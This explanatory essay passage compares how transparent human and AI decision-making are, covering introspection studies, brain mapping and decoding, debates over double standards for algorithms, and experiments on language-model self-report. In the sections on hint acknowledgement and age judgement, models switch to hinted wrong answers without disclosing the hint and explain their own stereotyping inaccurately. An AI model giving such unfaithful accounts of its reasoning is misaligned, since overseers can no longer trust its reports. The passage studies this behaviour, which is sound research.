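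People show more self-knowledge when they are asked better questions. In one study that Newell and Shanks review, 13 stockbrokers rated how much weight they gave to different facts about a company, and their ratings matched their actual decisions poorly (a correlation of 0.34). But people may know their own habits without being able to put a number on them. Clare Harries and colleagues had doctors make prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights behind their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In another study, researchers used structured interviews to describe how 19 flight instructors made judgements. For 12 of them, the description predicted their judgements better than a statistical model did.

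Careful interviewing also weakens choice blindness. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an expert helped some participants describe how they had chosen. These participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. However, a detailed interview may also help people remember which face they chose, which is easier than knowing why they chose it.

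*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people know what drives their own choices, in five studies with 1,144 people. In some, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and traffic noise, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they worked out from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

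Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study one participant's choices and estimate that person's weights. The observers' estimates were less accurate than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although only the observers earned money for accuracy. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does, at least for choices like these. Participants knew less about their overall strategy, which only 35% to 47% identified correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which few people do when shopping.

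Carruthers could accept all of this, because people might be interpreting themselves but with much better evidence than anyone else has. The participants had heard their own inner speech and noticed which features caught their eye, while the observers had only a list of choices. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the mind's structure makes gaps between thinking and reporting likely. In practice, people's self-reports are fairly accurate about what they weighed in a deliberate choice, but poor about influences they never thought to consider.

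### Wiring maps

The argument that people can inspect a digital chip completely relied on distinct states, exact readings and a known rule. Someone who bypasses a brain's owner and inspects the brain directly has none of these. The voltages of nerve cells and the strengths of synapses, the junctions between them, vary continuously, so a slightly inaccurate reading can't be corrected by rounding it to the nearest permitted value. No known law of physics prevents finer measurement, but nobody knows how fine would be enough.

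Neuroscientists have made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. They cut a preserved brain into thin slices, photograph each with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from slice to slice. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first map of a whole nervous system, the worm *C. elegans*'s, which they had traced by hand. Software now does most of the tracing.

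| Map | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | 302 | about 7,600 |
| Fruit fly, female brain (2024) | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | about 84,000 | over 500 million |

In October 2025 a team led from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A separate map of mouse brain tissue covers about one five-hundredth of the animal's brain, and people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons by hand when it appeared.

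The worm has less than a tenth as many neurons as the 6502 has transistors, and scientists have had its wiring for 40 years. The 6502's wiring was enough to run *Space Invaders*, but nobody has derived the worm's behaviour from its map. This is because every transistor follows the same simple rule, which engineers already knew, while the worm's neurons follow many different rules that the map doesn't include. The map doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It also leaves out neuropeptides, chemicals that some neurons release and that can affect unconnected cells. And because the map is of a dead animal, it doesn't show how hunger or experience changes the way the circuit works.

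In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues reported using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals didn't travel as the wiring map predicted, partly because neuropeptides carried some of them between neurons with no direct connection. The measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring map did.

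The map has still been useful. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to identify neurons that might make the worm back away from a touch, and confirmed their role by killing them with a laser. As with the adders in the microprocessor, it helped to know which behaviour they were trying to explain.

Researchers can also fill in missing rules by assuming what a circuit is for. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a simulated network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system. They didn't know the strengths of the connections, so they set them by training the network to detect motion. Its simulated neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In a mouse, scientists recorded about 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, then sliced up the tissue to map its wiring. Their data combine that map with recorded activity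 from part of the brain, though only for what that mouse saw.

### Reading thoughts from recordings

Another approach, decoding, looks for patterns in brain activity that go with particular thoughts, without considering the wiring. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. A program learned from these scans to predict how each person's brain would respond to any sequence of words. To decode a new scan, the program used a language model to propose many possible phrases and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

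A program that turned brain scans into text recovered the gist of what people heard rather than the exact words. When a speaker said she didn't have her driving licence yet, the program's output was that she hadn't even started learning to drive. It also worked on stories that people only imagined telling. It did barely better than chance on anyone whose scans it hadn't learned from, and people could defeat it by silently naming animals. In 2025 its developers cut the scanning needed for a new person to about an hour.

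Electrodes inside the brain give much more accurate results. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported using 256 electrodes to help a man communicate after motor neurone disease had left him almost unable to speak. A computer identified the words he was trying to say with up to 97.5% accuracy. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The electrodes also picked up some inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce, such as silent counting. As a safeguard, the researchers made the decoder start only after the user thought of a password.

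Brain scans can sometimes predict a person's choice before the person reports making it. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Up to ten seconds before people felt they had decided, the scans predicted which button they would press with about 60% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the scans may have picked up a slight leaning rather than a decision already made.

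None of these methods explains how the brain gets from one thought to the next. A decoder can recover the sentence "I'll take the early train" without showing what led to it. But if Carruthers is right that people learn what they have decided by interpreting sentences like that one, a good decoder would give an outsider some of the same evidence the person has.

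## Are computers more transparent than people?

Whether computers are more transparent than people depends on the level of description. An observer with full access can read every bit in a computer's memory, and nobody can read a brain that way. Yet most people would find a colleague's decision easier to understand than a file containing every bit. The table gives the level at which each advantage holds.

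| | Computer | Person | Advantage and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | exact, for digital machines | partial and approximate | computer, for bits, instructions and weights |
| Exact copying | routine | impossible with any known method | computer, for the same levels |
| Rerunning the same case | possible from a saved state | the person remembers the first time | computer, from instructions up to behaviour |
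| Changing one part and observing the effect | any bit or weight, as often as the tester likes | mostly only through what the person sees and hears | computer, from hardware to algorithm |
| Self-report | fluent, but unreliable about causes | fairly accurate for deliberate choices, poor for unnoticed influences | person, for reasons, though the evidence is mixed |
| Shared background with the observer | little, apart from human text in training | a similar body, upbringing and set of needs | person, for beliefs and aims |
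| Privacy rights | none of its own, though its owner may keep secrets | strong | computer, at every level below open behaviour |

Finding out what influenced a decision is easier when the case can be rerun. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's address affected the decision on her loan. If a program made the decision, the bank can change the address, run the program again and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer who gets the same file twice will remember the first decision. Researchers therefore give different versions of a file to different people, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the woman applying to be a crisis counsellor, and compare the averages. This can show what influenced the group, but rarely what influenced one person.

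Changing one part inside a person is harder still. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that an experimenter can't set a specific internal representation in a human participant and then ask about it, but has to work through pictures, words or sounds. A researcher can set a representation directly in a language model and then ask the model about it, and several of the newest experiments on machine self-report depend on this.

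Better brain scanners would not remove the difference in privacy between people and computers. Even if a scanner could read a judge's every thought, most people would think the judge had a right to refuse to be scanned. A program has no such right, but the company that owns it may still keep its workings secret.

### The double-standard argument

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He got six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm's owner kept the method secret, so he couldn't know how it had rated him. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner recount the case in *The Human Black-Box* and add that judges evaluate defendants every day without explaining how they arrive at their judgements.

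Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that many demands for transparent algorithms ask more of machines than anyone asks of people. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who make decisions give reasons for them, but can't reveal the mental workings that produced them.
2. Those reasons are generally good enough for practical purposes.
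3. Machines can give reasons of the same kind.
4. Asking machines for their inner workings therefore sets a higher standard for them than for people, which needs a special justification.

People who argue that computers are more transparent than humans cite research on hidden bias and a remark that a well-dressed young applicant is more likely than an unshaven one to get a loan from a human lender. Judges who have settled on an outcome they consider fair may search old cases until they find one that supports it. A judge can also list how much weight each factor had in a sentencing decision without knowing how the brain arrived at those weights.

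The second step uses Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is much more useful to her friends than a description of billions of neurons, even though the description would be more complete.

The third step uses borrowed examples of explanations that a car insurer's program could give. It could list which facts about a driver raised or lowered her predicted risk, or describe a similar customer who later had an accident. It could also tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

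Zerilli and colleagues criticize a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues fear that this requirement would keep useful systems out of medicine and law. They want the standard to depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They do allow a stricter standard for machines that become far more accurate and fair than people, since regulators might then want those machines to perform as well as they can.

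One objection is that a single algorithm can decide millions of cases, and they reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country. They also consider the objection that committees make people justify themselves to each other. In response, they cite a well-known experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies".

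The first step is right about inner workings, but later evidence suggests that people's reasons are more accurate than it implies. Morris and colleagues found that, for deliberate choices, people knew better than observers did how much weight they had given each factor. The third step overlooks the difference between reasons that sound human and reasons that are true. A list of influences may come from a simple formula that another program fitted to the answers, as LIME's does. But anyone with access to the insurer's program can check the statement about night driving by changing that number and looking at the result. A human underwriter could make the same statement, but nobody could check it so directly. On this kind of question, a machine can be more transparent than a person even if nobody examines its inner workings.

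### Why engineers need more than reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) defends the double standard with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. The plane's automatic system for adjusting its angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a wrong signal, the system pushed the nose down.

From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description is accurate but incomplete. Investigators most needed to learn that a single faulty sensor could bring the plane down, and they could learn this only from the design.

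Human behaviour sometimes needs a design-level explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people would. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this, but they see two differences between algorithms and people. Engineers can usually find out how an algorithm is built, whereas nobody can yet find out how most human decisions are produced. People also choose how to build algorithms and can change them, so they bear more responsibility for the results.

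This argument is convincing for anyone who has to investigate or repair a machine, and it refutes the general preference for explaining a decision by its reasons rather than by the machine's workings. It is much less useful to a rejected borrower, who wants to know whether the decision was fair and what she could change. Zerilli and colleagues were mostly thinking of people in her position.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some machines have no reasons to give. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 pixel values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀. One of the quantities it relies on might be

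x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

No everyday word describes this quantity, so nobody can turn it into a belief about dogs. An approximate translation into words might be wrong, and there would be no way to check it. On this view, people have to rely on a design-level explanation instead.

But the design-level explanation here is the formula itself, which readers can inspect without understanding it. The argument shows that a reason may be missing, but the formula doesn't replace that reason for the dog's owner or most engineers. It is also unclear how common such quantities are, because Cammarata's audit is disputed.

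### Unfamiliar mistakes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill doesn't dispute that machines are as transparent as people, but he argues that this isn't enough to dismiss concerns about their opacity. In his view, the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, while those behind machine decisions vary with each system's data and goals and change quickly.

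His extreme example comes from writers who fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips because it found a strange way of following its instructions. No human manager would do that, however poorly they understand their own motives. His more ordinary example is racism. People tend to be racist in predictable ways, and others know what to look for. A machine may pick up human prejudice and find new ways to act on it and hide it.

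Hill tests his own consistency by applying the same standard to people. If new kinds of people appeared who developed as fast as AI, in equally varied environments, and might be just as indifferent to everyone else, he argues that we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either.

Hill overstates how alike people are, since judges can give very different sentences for similar crimes, and some people have done monstrous things for reasons that others still find baffling. Machines are also uniform in a way that people aren't. Every copy of a program has the same code or weights, so testers can try one copy on a million cases and apply what they learn to the rest. But the tests may miss the unusual case that triggers a strange decision, and a new version can make the old results out of date. Hill's argument is the strongest of the replies where mistakes are rare and catastrophic, because people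 can't tell from a plausible reason that the process behind it is unfamiliar.

### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque. He thinks the experiments on invented reasons leave out what happens after someone gives a reason. People who explain their actions also commit themselves to acting consistently with the explanation, because others will criticise them if they don't.

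Suppose a manager tells a rejected applicant that she lacked experience, when he really turned her down because he disliked her accent. If he then hires someone with even less experience, his colleagues may object. To avoid this, he starts to pay attention to experience, so the reason he gave becomes partly true of his later decisions. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Peters cites studies of choice blindness in which people defended a face or policy they mistakenly thought they had chosen, and later preferred it.

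An explanation program does not make the system it describes follow the reasons it gives. In Peters's example, a program reports that a black-box system rated a prisoner as likely to reoffend because of his age, when the system had actually used his ethnicity. The next explanation will be just as wrong unless a programmer notices the error. Peters warns that people may trust such explanations too much, because they expect anyone who gives a reason to stick to it.

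This is a real difference, but it concerns later decisions. The applicant with the accent still got a false account of her own rejection. Peters also relies on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, but in hiring or lending a simpler explanation is that outsiders rarely see enough decisions to notice a pattern. His argument works best for judges and others who publish their reasons and have to answer to colleagues.

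The argument also applies less well to language models than to the paired systems Peters had in mind. A language model's stated reason stays in the conversation as part of the input to its later answers, so it can affect them. The effect normally ends with the conversation, since the weights don't change.

Zerilli later suggested testing whether a machine's explanations let people predict its behaviour at least as well as human explanations let them predict human behaviour. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two. There is now evidence on the machine side of the comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people predicted a language model's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanations, though the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations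 in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, but some prompts made the edits look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful.

### How well people think they understand a judge

Shared background helps people understand each other, but it may also make them overconfident. In each of three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues asked about 400 online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how a decision-maker reaches a decision. The decision-maker was a person for some workers and an algorithm for others. Half the workers gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail, which often makes people realise how little they know.

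| Decision-maker | Rating straight away | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist diagnosing from scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

After an attempted explanation, ratings fell by about two points for humans but only about one point or less for algorithms. This difference accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, a small effect, though it appeared in all three experiments.

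The researchers suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does the same. In another experiment, they told some of the 400 participants that assessing the risk of reoffending is easy and others that it is very hard. After trying to explain the judge's decision process, those told it was easy lowered their ratings of how well they understood it by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for the others. What people were told about the difficulty made no reliable difference to their ratings for the algorithm. In a further experiment, asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist reduced the drop from 1.06 to 0.36 points.

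These results show that people overrate their understanding of human decisions, but not that human decisions are as opaque as those of algorithms, because the researchers measured how well people felt they understood and didn't test what they knew. After the explanations, people still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, which could reflect real knowledge or leftover overconfidence.

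### Whether a model mentions the hint

People and language models can both explain themselves in words, so researchers can check how often an explanation includes what actually changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long text of reasoning before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one towards a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced.

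This happened 10,276 times with hints given in words. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 79.4% for a stolen answer key.

A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues reported much lower acknowledgement rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge counted more texts as acknowledgements. Applying a different scoring procedure to the same 10,276 texts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

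Someone who reads only a model's final answer would also usually miss the hint. A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

These rates look far better than those for the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, who almost never mentioned what had influenced them. But a hint in plain words is much easier to notice than the position of a pair of stockings in a row. The reasoning text is also closer to thinking aloud than to explaining afterwards, and people are more accurate when they think aloud too.

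The explanations models give afterwards are less impressive. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to judge a writer's age, told them the actual age, and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, but the model that described its own stereotyping most fluently also stereotyped the most.

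An explanation that leaves out a cause is also hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces its explanation in a new computation after it has answered. If the explanation omits a hint that influenced the answer, the new computation may not have used the stored information about the hint, or may have used it without putting it into words. The text is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

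### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can also put something into a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may insert a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
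3. On some trials, add the bread pattern to the activations in one layer while the model responds.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an insertion before it mentions bread, and then names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. On 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. Some failures were odd, as when it denied detecting a thought while the pattern for "ocean" was inserted, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

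Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large published models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma 3, and Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

| Model | Detected an insertion | Detected and named it | False alarms |
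|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not reported separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layers (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
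| Qwen 32B (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | not comparable | near zero |
| The same, after reading that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | not comparable | 0.6% higher |

The last pairs of rows show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it can't detect the insertion. Training may have taught it to deny having thoughts.

When Lederman and Mahowald's models detected an inserted concept but named the wrong one, their guesses had little to do with what had been inserted. Of Qwen3's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the models register that something is unusual and then make up what it was, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Their controls also give reason for caution, because under some insertions Qwen3 claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, though it reported an inserted thought more often.

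### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An accurate report doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model may correctly describe itself as a neural network because its training text included that fact. Lindsey therefore sets three further conditions. The report must change when the internal state changes. The model must not be able to work out the answer from its own earlier words. It must also internally represent the state as its own, so that inserting the concept of love into the model does more than make it say "love". He found only indirect evidence for this last condition.

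A good way to check that a model isn't just guessing about itself is to compare it with an outsider. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mind that an outsider can't get from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could tell whether its "temperature", a setting for how randomly it picks words, was high or low. But a different model did just as well when shown the same text, so the result was not evidence of privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to predict its own behaviour and did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

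Morris and colleagues found that people pass this test for some choices. The closest machine experiment is *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which trained language models to make choices using randomly chosen weights and then asked them how much each feature mattered. The models reported the weights well, and further training improved their reports, even on weights the researchers hadn't set. This is evidence of self-knowledge, though the models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves rather than observing each choice as they made it.

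Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think even privileged access is not enough. In the insertion experiments, "something inside me has changed" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials. To separate them, the researchers added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed to detect insertions often reported inserted thoughts on these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as an answer, the models couldn't reliably tell altered text from altered activations. The researchers don't conclude that models lack self-knowledge, and they expect that training could teach models to make the distinction.

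Even a model that perfectly distinguished altered activations from unaltered ones might not be representing anything about its own thinking. A program could simply print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number went above a threshold. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a more elaborate mechanism in Gemma 3, in which some features respond to many kinds of patterns inserted into the model's activations and switch off other features that would otherwise make it answer "no". The version of Gemma before its final training couldn't tell trials with insertions from those without, and claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials where nothing had been inserted.

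That circuit explains how the model detects a disturbance, but it could still work like an elaborate alarm. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also argues that accurate answers often can't establish introspection, and that researchers need to find a process inside the model that the state and the report share. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a step in this direction by changing a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same. Psychologists have to infer such a process from patterns in people's answers. Singh and colleagues think researchers can realistically look for it directly in a language model, because they can observe every step of the computation.
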